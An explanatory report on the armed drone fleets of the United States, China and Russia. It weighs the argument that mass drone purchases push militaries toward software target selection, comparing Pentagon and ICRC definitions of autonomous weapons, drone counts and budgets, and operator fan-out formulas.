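# Armed drone fleets of the United States, China and Russia and the pressure to automate weapons

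## Armed drones, autonomy and the argument that links them

An armed drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, that carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. The United States, China and Russia are all acquiring them in large numbers, and Russia and Ukraine have used them against each other on a far larger scale than in any earlier war. Many analysts expect that, because people cannot fly that many machines by hand, militaries will let software do more of the work, including choosing what to attack. Whether large fleets lead to this depends a good deal on which drones militaries buy and which part of the work the software does.

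### Four kinds of armed drone

The cheapest kind is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft, typically with four rotors, that a pilot steers into a target while watching its camera feed through goggles. A basic model costs about $500 and flies around 19 km before its battery runs out, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $500 Vyriy FPV drone just flew 110 km* (2026). More expensive models reach 70 km, and one with a denser battery, a lighter warhead and an added wing has flown a record 110 km. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists the crew as a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides on the attack. (Electronic warfare is the use of radio signals to jam, deceive or locate an enemy's equipment.)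 In total, it takes three to six people to hit one target with one FPV drone.

A one-way attack drone flies much further and destroys itself on impact. Most are modelled on the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia builds under the name Geran-2. According to CSIS's *Shahed-131 and 136*, it costs $20,000 to $50,000, carries 20 to 50 kg of payload at about 180 km per hour and has a range somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 km. A ground crew launches it, often from a container on a truck. In its original form, it then follows a programmed route to coordinates entered beforehand, without a pilot. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates that fewer than one in ten hit their target, but still ranks the Shahed as the most cost-effective munition in Russia's strike arsenal because Russia can afford to fire large salvos almost daily. The United States and China have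 both copied the design. According to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*, the American version, LUCAS, was first used in combat in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and the Chinese version, the Feilong-300D, appeared at an air show in 2024.

Before 2022, "armed drone" mostly meant a reusable aircraft in the class of the American MQ-9 Reaper. The Reaper has a wingspan of about 20 metres and a range of about 1,850 km, carries missiles and guided bombs, and costs roughly $30 million. A pilot and a sensor operator fly it over a satellite link, sometimes from another continent, while a much larger staff maintains the aircraft and studies the video. China's Wing Loong II and Russia's Orion belong to the same class.

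The newest kind is the collaborative combat aircraft, a jet-powered drone built to fly and fight alongside crewed fighters. The US Air Force's first two models, the YFQ-42A and the YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. Air Force planners originally aimed for a quarter to a third of the price of an F-35 fighter, or very roughly $20 million to $30 million, and a combat radius (the distance it can fly out and still have enough fuel to return) of more than 700 nautical miles, or 1,300 km. The aircraft is designed to fly itself using software while a fighter pilot or a controller gives it tasks, which requires a good deal of autonomy.

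For the price of one Reaper, which has a crew of two, a military could buy 60,000 basic FPV drones. Flying them all at once, crewed as Ukraine and Russia crew theirs, would take at least 180,000 people. No one proposes to do that, but cheap drones create a labour problem that expensive ones never did, because the same money buys drones that need far more people to fly.

### What the software does

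Software can take over three jobs on a drone. Automated flight keeps the aircraft level, follows a route and finds the way when satellite signals fail. Terminal guidance steers the drone through the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. Target selection means deciding which object or person to attack. Writers also describe a human as being in, on or out of the loop, and an imagined mission shows how these terms relate to the three jobs.

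Suppose a unit wants to hit an enemy supply truck on a road 15 km behind the front, using a drone whose software can do all three jobs. With a human in the loop, the drone flies itself to the road and marks everything on the video that looks like a truck. The operator rejects a civilian van, chooses a military truck and confirms. Terminal guidance then steers the drone into the truck. If jamming cuts the radio link in the final seconds, the drone still attacks the truck the operator chose.

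In the same mission with a human on the loop, the software selects a truck and begins its attack while the operator watches, with perhaps eight seconds to call it off. If the operator does nothing, the drone strikes. The value of this supervision depends on the radio link and the operator's attention. An operator with a dead radio or twenty video feeds to watch cannot supervise effectively.

When humans are out of the loop, the crew sets a target type, a search area and a time limit before launch, and takes no part in the mission afterwards. The drone attacks the first object that matches the target type, and the crew may or may not find out later what it was.

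Automated flight and terminal guidance worked the same way each time, and only target selection moved from the person to the software. Readers can therefore learn very little about who chose the target from a report that a drone "uses AI" or "flies itself". American policy does not rely on the loop vocabulary. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the policy's 2023 revision, pointed out that the Pentagon neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, a phrase that appeared nowhere in its policy.

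### Two definitions, three test cases

That policy is Directive 3000.09, whose current wording is in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it. The directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no "further intervention by an operator". This applies even if a supervisor can override the system, so the truck mission counts as autonomous whether a human is on the loop or out of it. With a human in the loop, the drone is semi-autonomous, the directive's term for a weapon intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Terminal guidance clearly falls into that category.

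The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same words. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines these weapons as systems that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors trigger the attack when they detect something that fits a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. The weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence. A weapon that is autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a pre-defined target does not meet the definition.

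Some sea mines lie on the bottom until a ship's magnetic field and engine noise match their settings, then explode. The ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, though "unsophisticated" ones, so a weapon needs no computer vision to qualify. The American wording seems to fit such a mine too, since no operator intervenes between laying and explosion, but the directive excludes mines.

Neither the American directive's definition of an autonomous weapon nor the ICRC's covers a homing missile that the person firing it has locked on to a particular tank. A missile that switches on its seeker only after launch, somewhere beyond the horizon, is harder to classify. Under the directive, it is semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the targets the operator selected. The classification therefore depends partly on how people use the weapon,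 as well as on how it works. Under the ICRC's definition, it would depend on whether the operator really fixed the target beforehand. A missile sent to a patch of sea to strike any ship matching a stored profile is autonomous under both definitions, because a general class of targets does not count as a specific group under the directive.

The third case is a drone that an operator sends against a particular column of vehicles, leaving the software to pick which vehicle to hit. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's definition, this drone can be semi-autonomous, because a particular formation of enemy tanks is one of the department's examples of a specific target group. But the ICRC objects to weapons whose user does not choose the specific target, and on the most natural reading that includes this drone, although a defender of the American approach could reply that the column was the target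 and a person chose it. If a military sends twenty drones at a column and lets them divide up the vehicles, the software makes twenty choices that the Pentagon may not count as target selection.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, would settle such questions by updating the existing terms. CSIS wants a larger change that covers orchestration software, which combines sensor data and assigns tasks across many drones and weapons. If a program at headquarters picks a truck as the target and sends the nearest drone to it, the drone may have only terminal guidance. Someone inspecting the drone would not find an autonomous weapon, even though no person chose the target. The ICRC sets aside computer tools that only help people decide, but the difference between helping and deciding becomes less clear when an operator approves suggestions faster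 than anyone could check them.

### From a few aircraft to mass use

The United States first fired missiles from a drone in combat over Afghanistan in 2001. The drone was a Predator, the smaller forerunner of the Reaper. For most of the next two decades, a few air forces were the main users of armed drones, flying small numbers of expensive aircraft where the enemy could rarely shoot them down. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army that draws on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, reports that only three countries had armed drones in 2010 and more than 40 had them by 2024. Meanwhile, a cheaper kind of weapon was coming into use. Shahed-131 drones struck the Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais in 2019, and in September 2022 Ukrainian forces recovered the wreck of a larger Shahed-136 that Russia had fired at them.

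FPV drones followed within months. Both armies began using them in late 2022, and by 2023 neither could do without them, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Shortages of artillery shells gave Ukraine another reason to buy them. Molloy reports that seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022, and that more than 500 companies made 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. *The $500 Drone That Kills a $3M Tank* (2025) attributes an estimated 65 percent of Russian tank losses to FPV drones. Molloy also credits small drones with about 80 percent of battlefield casualties. In July 2026 CSIS also gave a figure of roughly 80 percent, but for the share of strike missions in Ukraine, successful or not, that drones carry out on both sides.

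### The argument in four premises

Analysts linked mass drone purchases to autonomous attack before most of this had happened. An early example is *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023), an Associated Press report on an American programme to field thousands of attritable drones, which are cheap enough for a commander to accept losing them. CSIS makes the fullest case, and presents it as advice. It notes that each FPV strike takes three to six people and concludes that "software is the only way out". Others give the same reasoning as a warning. Both versions rest on four premises.

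1. The three states are acquiring more armed drones than people can fly one by one.
2. Human control fails at that scale, for lack of operators, radio links or time.
3. Militaries respond by giving target selection to software.
4. Each state's automation leads the others to automate.

Large production figures alone do not establish the premise about numbers. According to Molloy, Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or nearly 7,000 a day. Assuming, for illustration, that each crew launched five a day, about 1,300 crews of three to six people would be enough, or 4,000 to 8,000 people on duty. Relief crews, training and losses would multiply that several times, but a large army could still find the people. The strain on a force comes from the number of drones it wants in the air at once. The premise would be in doubt if that number turned out to be modest, or if the announced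 fleets existed mainly as orders and targets. It would also weaken if most of the drones were of the original Shahed type, which flies to fixed coordinates and needs no pilot.

The claim that human control fails combines three problems with different causes: too few operators, lost radio links and too little time. The shortage of operators gets worse as a fleet grows. Jamming can cut off a single drone as surely as a thousand, so if lost links turn out to be the main reason for automating, small fleets will automate too, and the size of the arsenal will explain much less than the argument supposes. The time available depends on how fast an attack unfolds and how many weapons arrive together. It would count against the premise if one person could direct many drones without making worse decisions, if attacks left minutes to think, or if links survived jamming. Some links already avoid the problem.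 Molloy notes that an FPV drone that trails a fibre-optic cable has no radio control signal to jam.

Even if human control does fail, militaries will not necessarily hand target selection to software. They might train more pilots, or automate flight and terminal guidance while people still choose the targets. Russia's Geran fits the premise poorly, because human control over it increased over four years while Russia built more of them. According to CSIS, the early Gerans flew a programmed route and could not send data back. In November 2023 one turned up with a 4G modem taped to its tail, probably to show Russian operators where drones were being lost. By mid-2025 nearly all carried a standard telemetry module, and that summer Russia began fitting mesh radios, which let each drone relay signals for its neighbours. Operators could then watch live video from deep inside Ukraine and redirect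 a drone in flight, which allowed them to hit moving targets. The same equipment could later support automated targeting, since at least one of the cameras has built-in computer vision and software could use the video to aim the drone.

Three states automating at once is not enough to establish the premise about rivals, because each may be solving the same problem for its own reasons, such as jamming on its own front or a shortage of recruits. Evidence against the premise would be programmes that keep to their schedule whatever the others do, or states that answer a rival's automated drones with better defences instead of automated drones of their own. Evidence for it would be planners who cite a rival when they ask for money or looser rules, and who change their requests when the rival's actions change. The rival's lead need not be real to create this pressure. CSIS says at one point that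 no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, though Russia has come closest with a model called the V2U. It later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", and gives this as a reason for the United States to start experimenting now.

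## How many armed drones each state is reported to have

None of the three governments publishes a full count of its armed drones. Journalists and analysts use five kinds of figure and often compare one kind with another, such as one country's purchase plan with another's factory output. Counts of existing drones that crews could launch are the hardest to find, but they are the figures needed to judge whether these states are acquiring more armed drones than people can fly one by one.

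### Five kinds of figure

The number in service is how many drones a military has and could use on a given date. Deliveries are the drones it receives over a period, usually a year. An order is a contract for drones that the manufacturer may not have built yet. Production capacity is how many drones the factories could make in a year if they had enough money, parts and customers. An announced goal is how many drones officials hope to have by a future date.

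A defence ministry might announce in January that it wants 100,000 drones by the end of the following year, then in June order 40,000 from factories that could build 60,000 a year. If the factories have delivered 15,000 by December, and units have crashed or used up 9,000 of those in training, 6,000 remain in service. An honest reporter could credit this country with 6,000, 15,000, 40,000, 60,000 or 100,000 drones.

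Writers can also turn one kind of figure into another as they repeat it. Molloy reports that Ukraine produced 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025. *UAVs* (2026), from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a research institute in London, cites a Forbes article of March 2025 in which 4.5 million is Ukraine's production target for the year. Ukraine may have hit its target exactly, but Molloy also reports that it used just over 200,000 drones a month, or about 2.4 million a year. The other 2 million might have gone into stocks and training or failed before launch, or some of them might never have been built.

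### Why stocks of small drones mean little

The number in service is a sensible measure of a tank force or an air force, because tanks and fighter jets last for decades, but it is a poorer measure of an FPV drone fleet, because in wartime those drones last for weeks. The average stock equals the number delivered each month multiplied by the number of months a drone lasts before a crew uses it, loses it or throws it away. An army that receives 200,000 drones a month and uses each one after three weeks holds about 140,000 at any time. An army that receives 10,000 a month and stores each one for 14 months also holds 140,000. If both started launching 200,000 a month, the first army could continue for as long as its factories kept up deliveries, while the second would run out in about three weeks.

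Ukraine, which fields around 400 types of drone according to CSIS, is close to the first case.

Small drones also go out of date quickly in storage. In Ukraine, according to IISS, one side changes its jamming and the other updates its drones' software within days. This repeats until the hardware reaches its limits and units switch to a new model. A stockpile of two-year-old FPV drones may therefore be of little use even if they all still fly. Large one-way attack drones stay useful longer because their makers can upgrade the design without replacing it.

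The number in service is a useful measure for the largest drones, but even small fleets need checking because a list of purchases doesn't show later losses or groundings. South Korea's army bought three Israeli-made Heron surveillance drones, which entered service in 2016. According to IISS, one was lost in 2024 when North Korea jammed its satellite navigation, another collided with a helicopter while landing in 2025, and maintenance problems have reportedly grounded the third.

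### A delivery figure taken apart

On 4 November 2026, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced a year's deliveries to Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) puts the total at over 25,000 systems. More than 24,000 are counter-unmanned aircraft systems (C-UAS), which find, jam or bring down other people's drones. The rest are just over 1,300 one-way attack drones and just over 100 vessels that operate on or under the sea.

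The one-way attack drones therefore make up about 5 percent of the total, so using 25,000 as the size of the drone fleet would overstate it by a factor of nearly twenty. Some of the vessels may also be armed, since the department said they were for both reconnaissance and strike, but it did not say how many. Some of the counter-drone systems may themselves be drones that ram others in flight. Neither possibility would change this estimate much.

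The 1,300 figure also counts deliveries. American forces used one-way attack drones against Iran in 2026, so the number still in service may be well below that. The price doesn't help establish the number either. The department spent about $782 million on the whole package, and even at $50,000 each, the top price of a Shahed, the attack drones would account for only about $65 million, less than a tenth of the total.

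### The United States: what Replicator delivered

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator programme in August 2023. According to *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025), Hicks promised American forces thousands of cheap drones within two years and said the Pentagon would also buy such weapons faster. The reason was China's ability to build ships, submarines, missiles and drones in large numbers at the same time.

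Current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the programme had delivered hundreds of systems by its August 2025 deadline, short of its goal of "multiple thousands". Responsible Statecraft reported that the Congressional Research Service also found that hundreds had been delivered. The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret.

Yet the programme's former director declared "mission accomplished" that same month (Maher, 2025, *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*). Much of the disagreement comes from whether people count drones delivered or drones ordered. MeriTalk reports that hundreds had been delivered and thousands more were on contract. Replicator roughly met its target if orders count, but the pledge was to field the drones, and the programme clearly failed to do that. Supporters also told The Washington Times (2025) that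 the more important aim was to change how the Pentagon buys weapons, which is harder to measure.

The programme had technical problems as well as slow paperwork. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that several of the chosen systems had repeatedly failed in tests, according to DroneXL's *Pentagon’s AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks, Gets Organizational Overhaul* (2025). The Pentagon then handed the programme to a new body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The failures make every later American figure less certain, because an order for a drone that does not yet work reliably is less likely to produce usable drones than an order for a proven one.

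### The United States: Drone Dominance and the Army

The Pentagon's largest current purchase of small armed drones is Drone Dominance, a $1.1 billion programme. The Pentagon holds contests called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly companies' drones, and buys from the best performers. Before the second contest, 49 companies took part in a 12-day qualifying event in Michigan, and 19 qualified (Terrill, 2026, *How startups are reshaping the Pentagon’s drone industry*).

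The first contest, early in 2026, led to orders for about 30,000 drones. After the second, in September, the Pentagon said it planned to buy about 60,000 more. The overall aim is to acquire more than 200,000 by 2027, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. These figures describe orders, planned purchases and a goal, not drones that units have received.

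If the Pentagon buys all 60,000, it will still need to order about 110,000 more to reach its goal, which exceeds the total from the first two contests. Two full contests remain, about six months apart, so the last should take place in the second half of 2027. The Pentagon has also added a smaller contest for "bomber" drones. Orders could reach 200,000 by the end of 2027 if there are no delays, though deliveries would come later.

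The drones have improved. In the first contest, only 24 percent flew 10 km. In the second, all 11 models that operators tested at long range reached 15 km. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models. Testing the drones before buying most of them should help the programme avoid some of Replicator's failures.

Dividing $1.1 billion by 200,000 drones gives $5,500 each, eleven times the price of a basic Ukrainian FPV drone. At Ukraine's 2025 rate of use, the 30,000 drones the Pentagon has ordered would last four and a half days, and the full 200,000 would last a month.

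The Pentagon uses the term "one-way attack" drones for both the programme's small drones, which fly about 15 km, and the Shahed-sized weapons it sent to Central Command. A Shahed flies at least 1,000 km and carries a far larger warhead, so a combined total would not measure any real capability.

The Army has a separate, larger goal. Its secretary, Daniel Driscoll, told Reuters in November 2025 that it aimed to buy at least a million drones within two to three years. It was then buying about 50,000 a year. Driscoll wanted soldiers to treat drones as ammunition rather than prized equipment, which is another reason to follow deliveries rather than stocks. Not all of the million would be armed. A senator opening a March 2026 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) noted that drones under 20 pounds (9 kg) do reconnaissance and find targets as well as strike.

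### The United States: larger aircraft

Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said in September 2026 that the service intends to field at least 500 collaborative combat aircraft by 2032. The first two models, the FQ-42A Vengeance and the FQ-44A Fury, have started to come off their production lines. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026), the Air Force asked for $996.5 million in 2027 to begin buying them. At the planned price of about $30 million each, that would pay for 33 aircraft, or somewhat more if the price is lower, as officials say. To reach 500 by 2032, the Air Force would have to buy more than twice as many each year after that.

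The Reaper fleet numbers in the low hundreds, and the Air Force plans to replace it with a cheaper design called the Massed Modular Aircraft. It expects to have 100 of the new aircraft by 2029 and 500 by 2032. If both programmes keep to schedule, the service will have about a thousand large armed drones in 2032. That would be a big increase for an air force, but only about 0.1% of the Army's million.

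The Air Force also plans to buy nearly 28,000 low-cost cruise missiles over five years under its Family of Affordable Mass Missiles programme. Officials class them as munitions and leave them out of drone totals, although one-way attack drones do much the same job, flying a long way to a target and destroying themselves there. Many analysts would probably count 28,000 similar weapons with propellers as drones if China or Russia bought them.

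### The United States: the money

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began with a budget of about $225 million, and in April 2026 the Pentagon asked for nearly $55 billion for it in fiscal year 2027, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. This is roughly 240 times as much. Most of the request depended on reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending bills by a simple majority, whereas ordinary defence spending bills need 60 of the 100 votes in practice. The request is therefore weaker evidence of a huge American build-up than commentators often suggest.

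Congress has so far left that money out. McDougal (2026), in *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*, found in August that none of the committees' bills included any of the $350 billion the administration wanted through reconciliation. The largest resulting loss McDougal lists is $54.6 billion for the autonomous warfare group. Several Republican lawmakers said a $350 billion reconciliation bill lacked the votes. Their party was working on a smaller one with $60 billion for the Pentagon, mainly to replace munitions used against Iran.

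The House Appropriations Committee put $1 billion for the group into its regular bill. Puresource News, a minor outlet, reports that the Pentagon had asked for $1 billion of the total through the regular budget and the rest through reconciliation. If so, the committee granted the full regular-budget request, and the rest depends on a reconciliation bill that may never pass. A billion dollars would be more than four times the group's first budget. The committee also gave $1.4 billion to the task force that buys counter-drone systems.

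The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists drone and counter-drone technology among the areas for extra money, but warns that progress will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone".

The defence budget was still not final in late November. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in September that Congress had not passed the annual defence authorisation act. On 23 November, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* that Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, thought Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation and expected the defence total to be closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion requested.

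The Pentagon could still find some of the money elsewhere. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June that without the bill the department would weigh spending on drones against spending on its most expensive weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request*. Even a firm budget would not determine how many drones the Pentagon could buy, because the full $54.6 billion would cover either almost 10 million small drones at Drone Dominance prices or about 1,800 collaborative combat aircraft.

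### Russia

Most Russian figures come from officials, who say how many drones the troops received but rarely which types. Vladimir Putin said in September 2024 that the armed forces had received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and that production would rise roughly tenfold in 2024. In April 2025 he put the 2024 total at more than 1.5 million and said that about 4,000 FPV drones a day were going to the front. At that rate, FPV drones alone would number 1.46 million a year, leaving almost none of the 2024 total for surveillance or long-range drones, so the daily figure may be a more recent rate. No outside body has checked either number.

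In the latest official statement, on 17 July 2026, Alexei Krivoruchko, a deputy defence minister, said that the number of drones delivered to the troops had "more than doubled compared to 2025". *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives no number for either year, and it is unclear which periods he was comparing. Assuming that deliveries in 2025 only matched the 1.5 million claimed for 2024, Russia would be on course for more than 3 million drones in 2026 if he was comparing the first halves of the two years. If he meant that the troops had already received more than twice as many as in the whole of 2025, the annual rate would instead be above 5 million.

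A doubling is believable, whatever the starting point. IISS describes the Russian drone industry as more centralised than Ukraine's and more closely controlled by the state, which lets it expand faster and make drones of more consistent quality. Ukrainian officials and manufacturers think this control holds back innovation, but Russia can often copy what Ukraine invents. It also has more money for experiments, such as its early investment in FPV drones guided through fibre-optic cable.

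Estimates of Russia's one-way attack drones are easier to check because Ukraine counts the drones Russia launches at it. In 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency estimated that Russia was making about 2,700 Shahed-type drones a month, plus about 2,500 decoys, which are cheaper drones meant to draw Ukrainian fire. CSIS reports that Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025. If that count includes decoys, as Ukrainian air force totals usually do, it closely matches the estimated monthly production of drones and decoys combined.

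General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, gave a much higher figure in January 2026. He said Russia was making 404 Shaheds of various types a day and planned to reach 1,000. At 404 a day, Russia would make about 12,000 a month, more than twice the number it launched in October. Russia may have expanded its factories or built up a reserve, and Syrskyi may have included smaller models that the intelligence agency left out. Ukraine also has a reason to publish high estimates, because it is asking allies for air defences. The safest estimate, based on the October launches, is therefore that Russia can supply at least 5,000 long-range drones a month, many of them probably decoys.

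### China

China's armed drones are the hardest to count. The Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress on the Chinese military, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), mentions only "a variety of UAVs" in its passage on airborne sensors, without giving a number. The report does give figures for China's intelligence and surveillance satellites (more than 359 in January 2024) and for Chinese military aircraft detected in Taiwan's air defence identification zone (about 2,771 that year).

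Much of what American officials publish about Chinese drones concerns their quality rather than how many China has. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, notes that the latest report describes Chinese efforts to build artificial intelligence into drones and train them alongside human operators (FDD, 2025). The previous year's edition judged that Chinese drones were "rapidly matching U.S. standards". DefenseScoop reported that a senior official told reporters at the time that China had not yet caught up.

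A 2025 analysis by the US Army's training and modernisation command, T2COM, names China's main models, from long-range surveillance aircraft to the armed Wing Loong and the CH-901, a small one-way attack drone launched from trucks. T2COM calls the inventory "robust and diverse" and expects China to be able to absorb heavy losses. China is also still adding types. According to Kadidal, in *China advances UAV programmes*, the state-owned manufacturer AVIC unveiled and flew three in 2026: a cargo drone, a surveillance drone and one with a hybrid power source. New models like these don't show that China's stock of weapons is growing.

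IISS can give exact figures for some of China's neighbours, such as the 23 Sea Guardian surveillance drones that Japan's navy plans to acquire by fiscal year 2032. Japan publishes its budgets and purchase plans in detail, while China publishes much less. Satellite images can partly make up for this when large aircraft are parked in the open. *Satellite Imagery Suggests a New Operational Concept for China’s Airpower* (Aita, 2026), a paper from a Japanese defence ministry institute, uses them to trace obsolete Chinese fighters along the coast of the Taiwan Strait. China has converted some of its retired J-6 fighters into drones, but a photograph of a parked airframe may not show whether it still needs a pilot. Satellite images also cannot show FPV drones stored in crates.

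The number most often quoted for China is a million small attack drones. It comes from Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones*, which is based on a conversation with one unnamed representative of Poly Technologies, a Chinese state-owned arms company. The representative said the company had an order for "almost a million drones for our government" and was turning other customers away. Defence Blog describes them as light kamikaze drones due for delivery by 2026, but the representative's quoted words don't mention the type, and Defence Blog says the specific type remains undisclosed.

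Other publications have since repeated the claim. DroneXL, for example, included it in an item about a Bloomberg editorial that urged the Pentagon to buy cheaper defences against drones. These reports probably all rely on the same salesperson, who had an obvious interest in making the product sound popular, so the repetition should not be taken as confirmation. The order may still be real. China has good reasons to buy a million small drones as it prepares for a possible war over Taiwan, and its industry could very likely build them.

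That industrial capacity is the best-supported fact about China's position. The Chinese company DJI controls about 90 percent of the consumer drone market, according to an American trade association that Robertson cites, and early in the war Ukrainian soldiers mostly bought DJI drones and adapted them. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) notes that China also leads the world by a wide margin in making batteries, which small electric drones need.

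China would still have to convert its civilian drone industry to military production, because a factory that makes camera drones does not supply warheads, secure radios or trained crews. Ukraine and Russia took about two years to do this under the pressure of war, starting from much weaker industries, so China could probably do it faster. Its capacity suggests that it could overtake the United States and Russia once a war began, but that capacity and its market share are very little evidence of how many armed drones Chinese units hold today.

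### Which comparisons the figures allow

| State | Figure | Date | Source | Kind of figure | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Hundreds of Replicator drones | August 2025 | DefenseScoop | Delivered | Good, though the exact number is secret |
| United States | Over 1,300 one-way attack drones for Central Command | 2026, to November | Seapower Magazine | Delivered | Good; an itemised official figure |
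| United States | About 30,000 small attack drones | Early 2026 | Harper | Ordered | Good |
| United States | About 60,000 more | September 2026 | Harper | Planned order | Fair |
| United States | Over 200,000 small attack drones by 2027 | September 2026 | Harper | Goal | Uncertain |
| United States | At least 1 million Army drones in two to three years, not all armed | November 2025 | Driscoll, to Reuters | Goal | Weak |
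| United States | 500 collaborative combat aircraft by 2032 | September 2026 | DefenseScoop | Goal | Fair; production has begun |
| Russia | Over 1.5 million drones of all types in 2024 | April 2025 | Putin | Claimed annual supply | Weak on the exact number, fair on the scale |
| Russia | More than double the 2025 level | July 2026 | Sputnik | Delivered, with no total | Weak |
| Russia | About 2,700 Shahed-type drones a month | 2025 | Ukrainian military intelligence | Estimated production | Fair; consistent with launches |
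| China | Almost 1 million small drones by 2026 | Undated | Defence Blog | Alleged order | Very weak |
| China | About 90 percent of the consumer drone market | January 2025 | Robertson | Sign of civilian capacity | Fair, but silent on armed drones |

A programme can safely be compared with its own target, as with Replicator's hundreds against the thousands promised. Russia and the United States can be compared only in very rough terms. The supply Putin claimed for Russia in 2024 was 50 times the number of small drones that the Pentagon had ordered through Drone Dominance by September 2026. His total includes unarmed drones and may be inflated, but even if only one drone in five was real and armed, Russia would still have received ten times as many in a year as the Pentagon had ordered. Russia launched about as many long-range drones in eight days of October 2025 as Central Command received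 in the first ten months of 2026. No figure supports a ranking that includes China.

These numbers support the first premise less than their size suggests. If Russia now receives 3 million drones a year and launches all of them, it launches about 8,200 a day. At five launches a day per crew, the rate assumed earlier for Ukraine, Russia would need 5,000 to 10,000 people on duty, from a force of several hundred thousand. Many of its long-range drones need no pilot. The United States would run out of drones long before it ran out of soldiers to fly them, because 1,000 such crews would use up the 90,000 drones it has ordered or plans to order after the first two contests in 18 days. The 500 collaborative combat aircraft would need only about 1,000 people if each had a crew of two, as a Reaper does, so the size of the fleet cannot be the main reason for letting them fly themselves.

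The premise is much stronger for a single mass attack. A force that launched 10,000 FPV drones in the same hour, with the usual three to six people for each, would need 30,000 to 60,000 people in position at once. The Pentagon has already ordered 30,000 drones, enough for three such attacks.

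## How many drones one person can control

CSIS counts three to six people in an FPV crew. Each extra drone needs another pilot, but the other crew members may be able to serve the whole group. Larger drones have had a similar limit. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising teams of machines, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, reported in 2019 that military drones needed at least one operator each. At that ratio, a state could fly no more drones at once than it had operators. Researchers who study how people work with robots have spent more than twenty years trying to increase the number of robots one person can control effectively at the same time, which they call the fan-out.

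### Neglect time and interaction time

Fan-out depends on two times, as Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, explained. Neglect time is how long a robot can carry on without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up to that level, including the time to understand the problem and decide what to do. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write the relationship as:

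fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The number of drones one person can control, called fan-out, depends on how long each drone can fly alone, because the operator can attend to others during that time. Fan-out is this neglect time divided by the time the drone then needs attention, plus one for the drone itself. A patrol drone that needs one minute of attention after every nine minutes alone has a fan-out of 9/1 + 1 = 10. A first-person-view (FPV) drone needs constant steering, so its neglect time is close to zero and its fan-out is 1, however good the pilot is.

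One person can control more drones if each drone is more independent or quicker to instruct, but improving one of these can worsen the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that works alone for long periods but takes orders only in formal logic. Writing the orders would use up all the time saved by the robot's independence.

A fan-out of 10 also leaves the patrol drones' operator no spare time at all. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. That would reduce the ten patrol drones to seven. In addition, drones don't take turns to have problems. If two need help at once, one has to wait, and a drone also waits when the operator hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the formula:

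fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each patrol drone waits an average of two minutes for the operator, fan-out falls from 10 to 9/3 + 1 = 4.

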